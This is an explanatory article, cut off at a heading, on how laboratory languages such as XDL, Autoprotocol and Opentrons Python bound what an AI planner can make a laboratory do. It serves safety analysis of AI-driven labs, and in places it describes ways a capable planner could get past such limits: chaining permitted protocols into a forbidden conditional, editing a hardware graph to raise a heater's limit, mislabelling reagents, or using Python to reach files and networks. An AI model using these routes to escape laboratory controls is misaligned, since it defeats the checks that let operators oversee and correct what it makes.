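# Laboratory Programming Languages as Limits on What AI Agents Can Do: XDL, Symbolic Lab Language and Their Relatives

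## Three ways to let an AI model run a laboratory

A laboratory programming language is a notation for describing an experiment precisely enough that machines can carry it out. Chemists and biologists have designed several since 2010. XDL controls a synthesis robot called the Chemputer, and customers of Emerald Cloud Lab use Symbolic Lab Language to order experiments from a remote, automated facility. The designers had human scientists in mind, but AI models increasingly write the experiments. When they do, the choice of language partly determines what the model can make the laboratory do.

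AI control of laboratory equipment is older than language models. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) dates the first case to work by Jan Żytkow and colleagues in 1990. Automated laboratories that choose their own next experiment are now called self-driving laboratories. *Autonomous ‘self-driving’ laboratories* (Tobias and Wahab, 2025) places most of them at level 3 of a five-level scale, where the system runs whole cycles of experiment and analysis and people step in only for anomalies. Language models then began writing the instructions. Coscientist, a GPT-4 system from 2023, searched instrument documentation, wrote code and ran chemical reactions. The equipment itself often lacks a common interface. *LAP* (Zhu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) counts 28 devices of 16 types in Berkeley's A-Lab, each with its own hand-written adapter. Somebody has to decide what stands between the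 model and the equipment.

The *planner* is the person or AI model that decides which experiment to run and writes it down. The *action space* is everything a planner can make the laboratory do through a given interface. An interface bounds the action space when it rules out some actions.

### One dye, three interfaces

A harmless example is diluting a blue dye in steps. A robot puts 200 microlitres of dye solution into the first of six small wells, A1, and 100 microlitres of water into each of the other five. It moves 100 microlitres from A1 to A2 and mixes, then does the same from A2 to A3, and so on to A6. Each transfer halves the concentration, so if A1 has concentration C, well n has C/2ⁿ⁻¹, and A6 has C/32. The robot then discards 100 microlitres from A6, and a plate reader measures how much 600-nanometre light each well absorbs. Absorbance in a dilute solution is proportional to concentration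 times the depth of the liquid, so the readings should halve from well to well. Without the discard, the liquid in A6 would be twice as deep as in the other wells, and A6 would give the same reading as A5.

**Function calls.** A function call is one request from a fixed menu of operations, with filled-in parameters. Suppose the menu has two entries, one that moves liquid between two places and one that reads a plate. The planner's requests look like this:

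```
{"name": "move_liquid",
 "arguments": {"from": "A1", "to": "A2", "microlitres": 100, "mix": true}}
{"name": "read_plate",
 "arguments": {"nanometres": 600}}
```

The whole task takes thirteen calls, twelve to move liquid and one to take a reading. The planner can make these calls in any order and repeat them any number of times. It cannot heat or spin the plate, because the menu has no entry for either.

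Software can check each call as it arrives, confirming that the volume is a number within the permitted range and that the well exists. The Model Context Protocol, Anthropic's standard for connecting models to tools, describes functions in this style. Zhu and colleagues object that such a description leaves out what makes an instrument different from a piece of software, such as its current state, its calibration and its need for exclusive use. A request to read a plate would pass these checks even if the plate were still on the pipetting deck. The loops and decisions also happen inside the planner, which receives the result of each call before making the next, so no complete experiment exists in advance for anyone to inspect.

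A menu of functions also does little to restrict an agent if one of them lets it write its own code. *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code* (2026) describes an agent that reaches a trapped-ion experiment through Model Context Protocol tools and uses them to develop its own experiments in the platform's native control code. The interface consists of function calls, but the agent can do nearly as much as a programmer could, so the system puts a separate safety boundary around the hardware.

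**A laboratory language.** A *domain-specific language* is a programming or description language made for one kind of task, here laboratory procedures. The planner writes a *protocol*, the full written procedure for one experiment, and hands it over whole. In Autoprotocol, a format for life-science experiments, two of the instructions for the dye would look roughly like this:

```
{"op": "pipette", "groups": [{"transfer": [
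   {"from": "dyes/0", "to": "dyes/1", "volume": "100:microliter"}]}]}
{"op": "absorbance", "object": "dyes", "wavelength": "600:nanometer",
 "wells": ["A1", "A2", "A3", "A4", "A5", "A6"], "dataref": "series"}
```

This resembles the function calls, and the set of operations is again finite. *Process-Level Representation of Scientific Protocols with Interactive Annotation* (2021) counts 35 operation types in Autoprotocol. But the experiment now exists as a document before any liquid moves, so a checker can read it from end to end, add up the volumes, and reject a protocol that draws 300 microlitres from a well holding 200. The checker would still not catch the missing discard step, because 200 microlitres fits in the well.

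But these languages limit what the planner can express. *Building an Open Representation for Biological Protocols* (Bartley, Beal and colleagues, 2023) points out that Autoprotocol has a strict linear order of steps with no branching, and that every well must be named. The planner cannot write "if A1 is too dark to read, start again with weaker dye". Such languages also tend to leave out arithmetic on the results. *LabCompiler* (2026) converts a written procedure into structured operations. In its worked example, the transfer and the absorbance measurement become operations, but the instruction to build a standard curve and calculate concentrations becomes an annotation for later analysis.

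A *compiler* is software that translates a written protocol into commands for a particular machine's pumps and other parts, and rejects a protocol that breaks its rules. Many compilers need a *hardware graph*, a file listing a machine's vessels, pumps and valves and how they connect. XDL is the standard example. In *A universal system for digitization and automatic execution*, Mehr, Craven and colleagues expand each XDL step into a tree that ends in *unit operations*, basic laboratory steps such as add, heat, stir or filter. Their software reports any module that the graph lacks. When they moved XDL to a second robot with no heater or filter, the software flagged the steps that robot could not perform. A compiler of this kind would reject the dye protocol on a machine without a plate reader.

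**General-purpose code.** Here the planner writes a program in a language such as Python, which can compute anything and use whatever files, networks and devices it can reach. For a pipetting robot from the company Opentrons, the core of the dye experiment is short (the lines that load the equipment and carry the plate to the reader are missing here):

```
for i in range(5):
    pipette.transfer(100, row[i], row[i + 1], mix_after=(2, 60))
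readings = reader.read()
if readings[600]["A1"] > 3:
    repeat_with_weaker_dye()
```

The loop replaces five separate instructions, and the last two lines express the decision that cannot be written in Autoprotocol. Opentrons' *Tutorial* does a similar dilution on a full 96-well plate, using about a dozen lines of Python to produce roughly a thousand robot steps. It also notes that any Python the robot can run can be part of a protocol. A protocol could therefore read other files on the robot's computer, or contact another machine if the network allows it.

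Checking is correspondingly harder. Opentrons supplies a simulator that prints every step before a run, but the simulator has no dye to measure, so it uses stand-in readings and follows only the branch they select. No checker can predict the behaviour of every possible program, which is a classic result in the theory of computation. The survey *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) lists runtime errors and the risk in sandboxing (confining the program to a closed environment) as the main drawbacks of letting agents act through code.

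Laboratories therefore use other checks on generated programs. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) lists several that a program may have to pass before it reaches hardware: a verifier, a digital twin (a virtual copy of the laboratory), a rule check and an authorization token. In *PRISM*, Hsu, Setty and colleagues (2026) run generated protocols in a digital twin to find collisions and steps in the wrong order, and they criticize existing protocol languages for offering little help with physical feasibility. So simulation is still necessary with a laboratory language, though the language gives the simulator, or any other checker, a simpler program to work on.

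Strong models can benefit from acting through code. In the prompts used in *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (2024), a model using structured calls could invoke one tool at a time, while a model writing Python could use loops and conditions. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) compared the two styles on 309 benchmark tasks and found that 11 of 14 models did as well or better with code. Three older OpenAI models lost 20 to 27 percentage points, mostly because they wrote line breaks incorrectly; the newest ones gained 4 to 11. In chains of twelve or more calls, models scored almost 19 points higher with code. Claude Sonnet 5 began to drop structured calls when a single step needed more than about 70, fewer than the 96 needed to fill a 96-well plate one well at a time.

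The functions in that study were dummies that returned their own arguments, so it measured only how well models write calls, not how well they do laboratory work. The margins of error for single models were also wide. Still, confining a model to structured calls used to reduce performance only slightly, and it helped some weak models. With a strong planner, the operator now gives up some performance, which is a continuing reason to widen the interface.

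### Languages with their own grammar and languages inside another

The line between a laboratory language and general-purpose code is less sharp than the three snippets suggest, because many laboratory languages are embedded in a general-purpose one, called the *host language*. *Biocoder* (Ananthanarayanan and Thies, 2010) explains that embedding spares users a new syntax and gives them the host's libraries and tools, while a language built from scratch can have exactly the grammar that the domain needs. The language it presents is embedded in C++, and Symbolic Lab Language is embedded in the Wolfram Language, but XDL has its own format, based on the markup language XML.

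In BioCoder, loops in the host language, C++, run during translation, so a loop that repeats an instruction ten times produces a protocol with ten instructions and no loop. Autoprotocol works similarly, using a Python library to generate the fixed list of JSON instructions.

What an AI planner can do depends on which of the two texts the laboratory accepts, and products described as laboratory languages can differ completely on this point. If the laboratory accepts only the finished JSON, the planner's Python has run somewhere else, and the laboratory receives only a list of instructions. If the laboratory runs the host program itself, as an Opentrons robot does, the planner can use everything in the host language as well as the laboratory commands, unless someone has restricted its access.

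### Limits on computing, on physical steps and on purpose

People who call an interface "restricted" may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

A limit on *computing* restricts the use of files, networks and calculation, regardless of the chemistry involved. The Autoprotocol instructions above provide no way to open a file or send a message, so a planner that can act only through them cannot steal a password.

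A limit on *physical operations* restricts which steps the machines will carry out, in what ranges and on which equipment. Such limits do not require a special language. Opentrons programs can be written in Python, but the software raises an error if a program loads the plate reader outside four permitted positions, and Opentrons' *Absorbance Plate Reader Module* lists only four wavelengths for the standard hardware. Some limits are built into the device. *Experiment-as-Code Labs* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) notes that many centrifuges will not spin with the lid open, whatever the controlling script contains. Other limits act during the run. *LabGuard* (2026) turns a written laboratory rule against mixing anything with sodium hypochlorite (bleach) into a monitor that blocks a transfer that would combine it with hydrochloric acid.

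A limit on *purpose or product* concerns what the experiment is for and what comes out of it. Almost nothing in the dye example is specific to dye, so the same thirteen steps would dilute a different liquid if one were put in the reservoir. Opentrons does not require a Python protocol to identify its liquids. *Experimental Biological Protocols with Formal Semantics* (2017) criticizes BioCoder, Autoprotocol and a similar language, Antha, for treating each sample as a labelled black box. Its alternative uses a simpler set of operations but tracks the amounts and concentrations of chemical species as they react, so that software can test requirements on the contents of a tube. Somebody still has to make sure that the bottle matches its label, and in Mehr and colleagues' system that is the chemist's responsibility.

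A small set of available steps is therefore weak evidence that few products can be made. Cooks, for example, make most dishes by cutting, mixing and heating.

### From reproducibility to safety

The older languages do not aim at the third kind of limit because their designers wanted to make protocols reproducible and portable. BioCoder appeared in 2010 as a response to published methods that other laboratories could not repeat. Its designers traced one procedure back through four papers, each of which said "as described previously". Autoprotocol, in circulation by 2017, gave remotely operated laboratories a common format for instructions. XDL followed in 2020 and was meant to let any suitable robot carry out procedures from the chemical literature. LabOP, which Bartley and colleagues published in 2023, borrows Autoprotocol's operations and adds branches and loops, so that people and different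 machines can carry out the same protocol. The use of such languages to make AI agents safer came later. Yang and colleagues want experiments written in a declarative form partly so that checks can guard against misaligned, mistaken or malicious scientists, human or artificial.

A language designed to prevent misunderstandings may not restrict a planner that understands it very well. Bartley and colleagues describe what happens when an experiment needs a decision that Autoprotocol cannot express. The laboratory runs one fixed sequence to its end, and then a person looks at the outcome and picks the next sequence. A capable AI planner can take that person's place. It reads the six absorbances, works out that the dye was too strong and submits a second protocol. Together, the two protocols carry out a conditional that neither could contain. The lack of conditionals limits what a single protocol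 can do, but it would limit the planner only if the planner could submit just one. Some restrictions should hold against any planner, because the interface offers no way to express the forbidden thing. Others may have held so far only because no planner was good enough to get the same result through a series of permitted steps. Which of the limits in XDL, Symbolic Lab Language and their relatives depend on the planner being weak?

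## How XDL describes a synthesis and the Chemputer runs it

XDL stands for Chemical Description Language, with the X representing the Greek letter chi. Lee Cronin's group at the University of Glasgow developed it and also built the Chemputer, a robot that makes chemicals in batches, much as a chemist does at a bench. The robot puts reagents into a flask, stirs and heats them, separates the product from the leftovers and dries it.

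The centre of the machine is a row of syringe pumps and valves called the backbone. *Digitization and validation of a chemical synthesis literature database in the ChemPU* (Rohrbach, Šiaučiulis and colleagues, 2022) describes a typical backbone as having six of each (ChemPU is a later name for the Chemputer). Every valve connects to a pump, the valves beside it, a waste container and three or four bottles or pieces of equipment. To move a liquid, a pump draws it in by one route and pushes it out by another. Most of the equipment is standard laboratory ware: a hotplate, a filter, a separator for liquids that do not mix, and a rotary evaporator, which removes solvent under reduced pressure.

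Sebastian Steiner and colleagues in Cronin's group presented the Chemputer in *Science*, online in 2018 and in print in 2019. Chemistry World reported the results for the three medicines the Chemputer made. Yield is the amount of product as a share of the theoretical maximum.

| Product | Use | Chemical steps | Hours | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diphenhydramine hydrochloride | Sleep aid (Nytol) | 4 | 77 | 58% |
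| Rufinamide | Anticonvulsant | 3 | 38 | 46% |
| Sildenafil | Viagra | 4 | 102 | 44% |

Manual synthesis of rufinamide gave 38%, so for that drug the robot did slightly better than a person.

Programming was the Chemputer's weak point. The robot ran on Chemical Assembly, or ChASM, a list of low-level commands such as "start stirring the reactor". An early form of XDL already existed, but Mehr and colleagues recall that chemists had translated these syntheses into low-level instructions by hand. The work was slow and error-prone and required detailed knowledge of the robot, and the resulting instructions could not be used on another machine. In their 2020 system, chemists normally programmed the robot through XDL, and software did the translation.

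### Turning a published procedure into XDL

An XDL description of a synthesis usually starts from a paragraph in a journal, which leaves out much of what a trained chemist would supply. The group's patent application, *AUTOMATED CHEMICAL SYNTHESIS PLATFORM* (2023), mentions equipment, washing and flushing with inert gas as typical omissions.

Mehr and colleagues wrote SynthReader, a program that converts these paragraphs into XDL. It uses fixed rules and no large language model, and it works in three phases.

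- **Tagging** labels the parts of each sentence. A number followed by "mL" is a volume, for instance. SynthReader has 16,582 such patterns, most of which the software generated from smaller fragments. No list could hold every chemical name, so a statistical classifier looks at runs of two to four letters and estimates whether a phrase resembles a chemical name or ordinary English.
- **Interpretation** attaches the quantities, temperatures and durations to the right actions.
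- **Conversion** turns each action into one or more XDL steps and fills some of the gaps. If the text says to heat a mixture "to reflux", meaning to boil it and return the condensed vapour to the flask, the software looks up the solvent's boiling point. For a mixture in toluene it writes 110.6 °C. When two liquids separate into layers, it compares their densities to work out which layer holds the product.

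One word in a procedure can change which liquid the software keeps. In the published procedure for lidocaine, a local anaesthetic, the chemist shakes a solution with acid and then "washes" it with water. Chemists normally discard the liquid used for washing because it carries off impurities, but here the water carries the product. The patent application records a change from "washed" to "extracted", which makes the software keep the watery layer and discard the other. Mehr and colleagues' paper, however, describes the lidocaine text as unmodified.

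Chemists make such corrections in ChemIDE, an editor that displays every XDL step as an English sentence with editable fields. Mehr and colleagues measured SynthReader's accuracy on 42 procedures, before and after revising the text, and they warn users not to trust its output blindly. After making corrections where necessary, they ran 12 published syntheses on the Chemputer. The yield of lidocaine was 53%, and a five-step route to AlkylFluor, a reagent for adding fluorine to molecules, gave 23% overall.

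A planner can write XDL directly without any of this software, as language models now do. The later stages process the file the same way, whoever wrote it.

### What an XDL file contains

An XDL file lists the vessels a procedure needs, the reagents, and the steps in order, though details of the format vary between versions. The following example purifies potassium alum, a salt used in pickling. It starts with a solution that holds as much alum as it can at room temperature. Colder water holds less, so crystals form as the solution cools. The vessel is a jacketed filter, which has a porous plate at the bottom and an outer jacket for heating or cooling.

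```
<XDL>
 <Synthesis>
  <Hardware>                  <!-- abstract vessels -->
   <Component id="filter" type="filter"/>
  </Hardware>
  <Reagents>                  <!-- liquids the machine must have -->
   <Reagent name="alum solution"/>
   <Reagent name="ethanol"/>
  </Reagents>
  <Procedure>                 <!-- steps, in order -->
   <Add vessel="filter" reagent="alum solution"
        volume="100 mL" stir="true"/>
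   <HeatChill vessel="filter" temp="5 °C" time="1 h" stir="true"/>
   <Filter vessel="filter"/>  <!-- crystals stay on the plate -->
   <WashSolid vessel="filter" solvent="ethanol" volume="20 mL"/>
   <Dry vessel="filter" time="1 h"/>
  </Procedure>
 </Synthesis>
</XDL>
```

The XDL file doesn't specify pumps, valves or bottle positions. "Filter" refers to an abstract vessel, and any real vessel with the right capabilities can be used for it. The file also has no field for the purpose of the experiment.

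Mehr and colleagues counted 44 top-level steps in 2020, and Rohrbach and colleagues gave the same number two years later. The main ones are these:

| Step | What the machine does | Main parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Add | Puts a reagent into a vessel | Vessel, reagent, amount, speed, stirring |
| Transfer | Moves a mixture between vessels | Source, destination, volume |
| Stir, Wait | Mixes, or lets time pass | Vessel, time, stirring speed |
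| HeatChill | Brings a vessel to a temperature and holds it | Vessel, temperature, time, stirring |
| Separate | Mixes two liquids, lets them settle and divides the layers | Solvent, volume, repeats, product layer, destination of each layer |
| Filter, WashSolid, Dry | Collects, rinses and dries a solid | Vessel, solvent, volume, time |
| Evaporate | Removes solvent | Vessel, temperature, pressure, time |
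| EvacuateAndRefill | Replaces air with inert gas | Vessel, gas, number of cycles |

The parameters require the writer to be precise. A journal article may say only that the chemist put a flask under nitrogen, but EvacuateAndRefill needs a number of cycles. Rohrbach and colleagues point out that writing a procedure in XDL does not supply the missing number. Somebody has to find a good value by experiment, and the file then records it for the next user.

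### The hardware graph

In the hardware graph of a particular machine, each pump, valve, vessel and bottle is a node, and each tube is an edge joining two nodes.

The patent application gives rules for drawing the graph. A syringe pump has one edge, because liquid enters and leaves by the same opening. A valve has one edge for each port. A filter has two, one for liquid entering at the top and one for liquid leaving at the bottom. Two pieces of equipment can connect only through a valve. The graph usually records a heater or stirrer as a property of the flask it serves rather than as a separate node.

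Nodes also carry practical details, which in Rohrbach and colleagues' system include a device's network address and temperature limits. The graph therefore gives the control software a wiring plan and also describes what the machine can do.

The software can adapt a template graph of the laboratory's machine to each experiment, so a chemist does not have to draw a new one. It works out from the XDL file which modules, temperatures, volumes and reagents the procedure requires. It then compares this list with the template, deletes the unused modules, and assigns the reagents to free bottle positions. For the alum procedure, it would delete the separator and the rotary evaporator and assign the alum solution and ethanol to two empty positions. A person then connects the actual bottles.

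### From one step to many commands

Compilation combines the XDL file with the graph file. In the Cronin Group's Python package, one command loads the XDL file, a second prepares it for a given graph, and a third runs it on the robot.

Most of the work happens in the second command, which the patent application divides into nine stages. The compiler first records the waste container, vacuum line, valve and gas supply closest to each node. It checks that the graph has every component the procedure needs and a flask for every reagent. It then replaces the abstract vessels with real ones and fills in the details that the XDL file omits. Finally, it logs any warnings and reports whether the procedure is ready to run.

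The compiler also adds steps that the chemist did not write. In the alum example, the solution would otherwise drain through the porous plate before crystals formed. To prevent this, the compiler inserts steps that either push inert gas from below or fill the space under the plate with solvent. Every liquid passes through the same backbone, so the compiler adds a rinse after each transfer and chooses the solvent by rule. It then removes unnecessary rinses, such as one between two additions of the same reagent, and switches off the stirrer of any vessel that has become empty.

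The single line that adds 100 mL of alum solution becomes a long series of commands. The robot prepares the filter, starts the stirrer, and turns the valves. It then fills and empties a syringe, ten times if the syringe holds 10 mL, and rinses the backbone. In Rohrbach and colleagues' collection, the average procedure had 20 high-level steps, which expanded into 266 operations such as StartStir, WaitForTemp and ApplyVacuum, or about 13 per step.

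Compilation stops with an error message if a module is missing, if the heater or chiller cannot reach the required temperature, or if there are too few free positions for the bottles. If the vessels are too small, the software may propose a smaller batch. Otherwise the user has to change either the procedure or the machine and its graph.

The output is an executable file that contains a hash of the graph, a short code calculated from the graph's contents. The robot's controller will not run the file with a different graph, which prevents a procedure compiled for one layout from running on another by mistake. The check cannot detect that somebody has swapped two bottles without updating the graph, because the hash would be unchanged.

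### Simulation and the physical run

Before using real chemicals, the operator can run the compiled procedure on a digital copy of the machine. *A programmable modular robot for the synthesis of molecular machines* describes recent Chemputer work in which the same operations that drive the hardware can run on its digital representation. The operator can find errors in the commands this way, but the chemistry can still cause problems. Rohrbach and colleagues had to revise some procedures because solids formed unexpectedly and blocked the tubes.

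In the physical run, the controller sends each command to the device at the address in the graph. Sensors supply some of the information that a chemist would get by looking. Water containing dissolved salts conducts electricity much better than most organic solvents, so a conductivity sensor can find the boundary between two layers as they drain from the separator. When Rohrbach and colleagues ran one procedure 12 times, it succeeded 10 times, with an average yield of 94%. Both failures happened because the system located the boundary between layers incorrectly.

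Early Chemputers mostly carried out their commands without checking the results. *An integrated self-optimizing programmable chemical synthesis and reaction engine* describes cheap sensors and analytical instruments that were added later. These let the robot slow an addition if the mixture gets too hot, or stop when a colour changes.

The controller does not necessarily verify the identity of its product. Rohrbach and colleagues added a chromatography unit, which purifies a mixture by washing its components through a column at different speeds. Each component produces a peak in the detector's signal, and the controller collects the component with the largest peak as the product. This works well for a reliable reaction and needs no further instruments. But the method selects the product by peak size, not chemical structure, so it could not be used to check which substances the robot makes.

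### The same file on four robots

Rauschen, Guy and colleagues ran the broadest test of whether XDL procedures can move between machines, published in 2024 as *Universal chemical programming language for robotic synthesis repeatability*. They used a Chemputer and an Opentrons pipetting robot in Glasgow, and a second Chemputer and a Kinova robot arm in Vancouver. Each reaction took around 50 lines of XDL, and they report yields of up to 90% per step.

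The reaction that ran on all four systems joined an acid to an amine to form an amide bond, which is very common in medicines. The Vancouver team developed it on the robot arm, where 83% of the starting acid turned into product. Running the same XDL on the Vancouver Chemputer converted all of the acid, and the Glasgow Chemputer gave a yield of 93%. The Glasgow team then turned the procedure into a reusable template and ran it on the Opentrons robot with five different amines, all of which reacted.

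This reaction needed only Add, Stir and Wait steps. The other two case studies involved filtering, evaporating and separating, and they ran only on Chemputers. The experiment therefore shows that simple procedures can move between very different robots and complex ones between similar robots.

The transfers between the two Chemputers show that a shared file can help one lab reproduce and improve another's synthesis. The Vancouver team sent Glasgow a procedure that yielded 59%, and Glasgow got the same yield on its first attempt. Because the XDL and the graph showed how the Vancouver team had dried the product solution, the Glasgow chemists noticed that a drying flask was wasting material. They replaced it with a cartridge and reached 71%, and Vancouver then got 72% with the improved version.

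A three-stage synthesis was less consistent. Vancouver made an intermediate compound in 45% yield and converted it to the final product in 82% yield, with some manual work. Glasgow automated nearly everything and got 88% and 47%. The overall yields are similar, at about 37% and 41%, but the yields from the intermediate to the final product differ because the two laboratories crystallized the product differently. A chemist typically dissolves a solid in "a minimal amount" of solvent, adding a little at a time until no solid remains. The XDL of that time required a fixed volume, which could be too large and leave some product in solution.

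Each type of robot also needs its own software to connect XDL to its hardware. Engineers identify which XDL steps the robot can perform and write a *binding* for each, the code that turns an abstract step into that robot's commands. An Add step drives syringe pumps on the Chemputer and a pipette arm on the Opentrons robot. For volatile solvents, the Opentrons binding wets the pipette tip first to keep the volume accurate. This engineering work remains a barrier to wider use. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026), a paper on AI agents for self-driving laboratories, finds that practical deployment still takes substantial engineering beyond automating the written protocol.

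### XDL and Chemify in 2026

*Achieving Operational Universality through a Turing Complete Chemputer* (January 2026) still presents XDL as a hardware-independent language whose abstract operations compile to executable ones.

XDL has gained features since 2020, so a limit found in that year's version may no longer apply. *Reaction blueprints and logical control flow for parallelized chiral synthesis* (Šiaučiulis, Knittl-Frank and colleagues, 2024) added variables, repetition and *blueprints*, which are reusable procedures that accept different reagents and conditions. The 2026 paper added steps that depend on a condition. Anyone may propose a change to the public version, but the project's maintainers must approve it.

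The main commercial user is Chemify, a company that Cronin founded in 2022 to make molecules to order. SCI's *How Chemify is building a bridge to digital chemistry* describes Chemify's platform as combining a chemical programming language, robots and a database of reactions. In December 2025 Chemify announced a $1.6 million Gates Foundation grant for work on tuberculosis drugs. Insight Partners (2026), an investment firm, calls XDL the company's "proprietary programming language", although Cronin's group has published an XDL package openly. Chemify's internal version may well differ from the public one.

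Chemify's customers do not have to write XDL. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 312*, Cronin describes customers asking for molecules that act on a certain protein or have a certain colour, and the company working out how to make them. If an AI model ordered molecules this way, the company could refuse for reasons unrelated to XDL. But when a model sends XDL files straight to a robot, there is no such check unless the laboratory adds one.

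### Steps, equipment and reagents

What such a model could make depends on the list of steps, the equipment in the hardware graph and the reagents in the bottles. XDL controls only the list of steps.

A planner that can submit only XDL files cannot order an operation that has no XDL step. None of the steps in the table above opens a computer file or sends a message, so XDL also limits what the planner can do on a computer, as Autoprotocol's instructions do. But the list excludes little ordinary chemistry. Mehr and colleagues ran SynthReader on 559 procedures from the journal *Organic Syntheses*, and it processed 523 of them without a fatal error. They calculated that six basic modules would be enough for about 60% of the 523, a low-temperature module would add another 30%, and all thirteen types of module would cover 521. They did not run all those procedures, but their analysis suggests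 that a lack of equipment rules out far more published syntheses than a lack of XDL steps does.

The laboratory controls the equipment, and XDL's compiler rejects a procedure whose needs do not match the graph that describes it. This check depends on the graph being accurate. A planner with permission to edit the graph could add a heater that does not exist, and the procedure would compile but fail at the machine. A more worrying edit would raise the temperature limit of a real heater. The compiler would then accept a step it should have rejected, leaving only the heater's own safety controls to stop it. The check can constrain a capable planner only if someone else controls the graph.

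Reagents are the least constrained part of the language, because the compiler treats a reagent mostly as a name. In one synthesis in the patent application, the chemists shortened the names of two mixtures to "Mn solution" and "W solution" because the robot's connection could not handle long ones. The procedure gave the right crystals on two different robots. The software does use names to look up boiling points and densities, so a false name can spoil an experiment, but the file still compiles if the bottle in the graph has the same label.

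The contents of the bottles largely determine the product, so changing the reagents can give a new product without any new kind of step. Rohrbach and colleagues made four related compounds with one procedure by combining two versions of one starting material with two of another. Rauschen and colleagues did the same with their five amines.

The person who stocks the machine therefore has more control over what it makes than the designer of the language does. A Chemputer that holds only alum solution and ethanol will produce little except alum crystals, even with an excellent planner.

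## Loops, conditions and Turing completeness in XDL

The alum procedure is a list of steps that the robot carries out once, in order, whatever happens in the flask. Chemists, however, also add acid until a mixture reaches a certain pH, or look at its colour before deciding what to do next. To automate this kind of work, Cronin's group added loops, and later conditions, to XDL. This made the language *Turing complete*, meaning it can express any computation, given unlimited memory. This could weaken XDL as a limit on an AI planner, because no software can predict in every case what a program in a Turing-complete language will do.

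### Loops without branches

By 2024 XDL could already repeat steps using a Repeat block, which ran its contents once for each item on a list. Šiaučiulis and colleagues combined these blocks with blueprints, which work like functions in ordinary programming. A blueprint can give amounts as ratios, and the software calculates each volume from the density and molecular weight of the actual reagent. With one nested Repeat block, the chemists combined two aldehydes with two other starting materials, and the robot made all four products in a single run of nearly 28 hours.

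The list in such a block is complete before the run starts, so software can write out every experiment in advance. The DoUntil step is less predictable because it repeats its contents until a sensor reading meets a criterion. *An integrated self-optimizing programmable chemical synthesis and reaction engine* describes using sensor feedback this way for a reaction whose duration depends on the starting material. The robot ended the reaction when the colour of the iodine faded.

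Daniel Gahler and colleagues write in *Achieving Operational Universality through a Turing Complete Chemputer* that XDL as of 2024 was not a programming language. They compare it to HTML, the language of web pages, which also lacks general "if" and "else" instructions. In their example, the old XDL could not tell a robot to add reagent A only if a mixture turns red.

A threshold loop can imitate some conditional branches. For example, "Add A until the mixture is no longer red" would add A to a red mixture but not to a colourless one, provided the software checks the colour before the first addition. But this works only if A removes the red colour. The old XDL also had no general way to store the result of such a check and use it in a later step.

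Chemists who needed such decisions wrote them in Python. The sensor-controlled steps were Python classes whose code checked the current state and returned a list of steps to run next. For one reaction, Rauschen and colleagues used a separate feedback program that took a sample every ten minutes, measured the remaining starting material and determined when to stop. The chemists then wrote a suitable duration into the XDL file as a fixed number. A planner that could submit only XDL files was limited to the choices developers had built into the steps. To branch freely, it had to be able to add Python steps.

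### The Measure step and the condition argument

The new version of XDL has a Measure step, which compares a sensor reading with a given value and stores the answer, true or false, under a name. Any later step can refer to that name in a "condition" argument, and the robot skips the step if the condition is false. The red mixture now takes two lines, and a third can say what to do otherwise:

```
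<Measure step_id="is_red" target="reactor" quantity="colour"
         comparison_value="red" true_if="equal"/>
<Add vessel="reactor" reagent="A" volume="5 mL" condition="is_red"/>
<Wait time="10 min" condition="not is_red"/>
```

A condition can also combine several answers, for example that the mixture is red, is below 50 °C and has a pH between 4 and 9.

The robot can still take the wrong branch. The stored answer doesn't update if the mixture changes colour a minute later, so the writer has to make the program measure at the right moment. Sensor readings are also sometimes wrong. In the iodine experiment, fixed colour thresholds were unreliable because the light in the room changed, and the chemists found the rate of colour change was a better signal.

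### A computer made of coloured vials

Gahler and colleagues used the new XDL to build a Turing machine, to prove that the language is Turing complete. A Turing machine is an imaginary computer, described by Alan Turing in the 1930s, that has a tape of cells, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, and a current state. For each combination of state and symbol, a look-up table gives the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state. With enough tape, such a machine can run any algorithm.

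The proof has to show that a Turing machine and XDL can simulate each other. One system simulates another if it can reproduce all of the other's functions completely and deterministically. If A simulates B and B simulates C, then A also simulates C.

- **A Turing machine can simulate XDL.** Textbooks already prove that a Turing machine can simulate an ordinary computer, and an ordinary computer can run XDL files in simulation mode. This covers the control logic only. Gahler and colleagues accept that chemistry itself is rarely fully deterministic.
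- **XDL can simulate any Turing machine.** This was the missing half, and it needs conditions. The XDL program has to read a symbol and then do different things depending on what it finds.

They then ran the second half on a real Chemputer with three pumps, five valves, a camera and rows of vials. Eight vials served as the tape. Each could be empty or hold an orange, blue or green liquid, which gave four symbols. Another row of eight vials marked the head's position with a single orange vial, and two more vials encoded the state.

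The program is a set of nested blueprints. The outermost one, TuringMachine, repeats until the state is HALT. In each cycle, ReadState and ReadTape use Measure steps to identify colours, and LookUpTable uses conditions to choose the matching rule. The rule calls smaller blueprints such as WriteOneMoveRight. To run a different algorithm, the chemists changed only the look-up table and the starting colours.

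One demonstration was the *Busy Beaver* problem, which asks how many ones a machine with a given number of states can write on an empty tape before it stops. With three states the answer is six. The following rules achieve it, with an empty vial as 0 and an orange vial as 1:

| State | Vial is empty (0) | Vial is orange (1) |
|---|---|---|
| A | Write 1, move right, go to B | Write 1, move right, halt |
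| B | Write 0, move right, go to C | Write 1, move right, stay in B |
| C | Write 1, move left, stay in C | Write 1, move left, go to A |

Starting at the third vial in state A, the machine stops after 14 steps:

```
start      0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0    state A, vial 3
step 1     0 0 1 0 0 0 0 0    state B, vial 4
step 6     0 1 1 1 1 0 0 0    state B, vial 3
step 11    0 1 1 1 1 0 1 0    state C, vial 6
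step 14    0 1 1 1 1 1 1 0    halt
```

The other main demonstration added 5 and 3. The numbers were written in binary as 101 and 0011, separated by a blue vial. The machine takes each 1 from the left-hand number, carries it five vials to the right and adds it there. The last digit of 101 is worth 1, so 0011 becomes 0100, which is 4. The machine skips the middle digit, which is 0. The first digit is worth 4, which brings the total to 1000, or 8. The machine then empties the vials on the left. The program needs eleven states, so one state vial with four possible colours would not have been enough.

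An AI planner already runs on a computer, so it gains nothing useful from being able to calculate with vials. The new XDL steps also don't let it open files or send messages. Turing completeness matters mainly to whoever has to check the planner's protocols.

### What a checker can no longer guarantee

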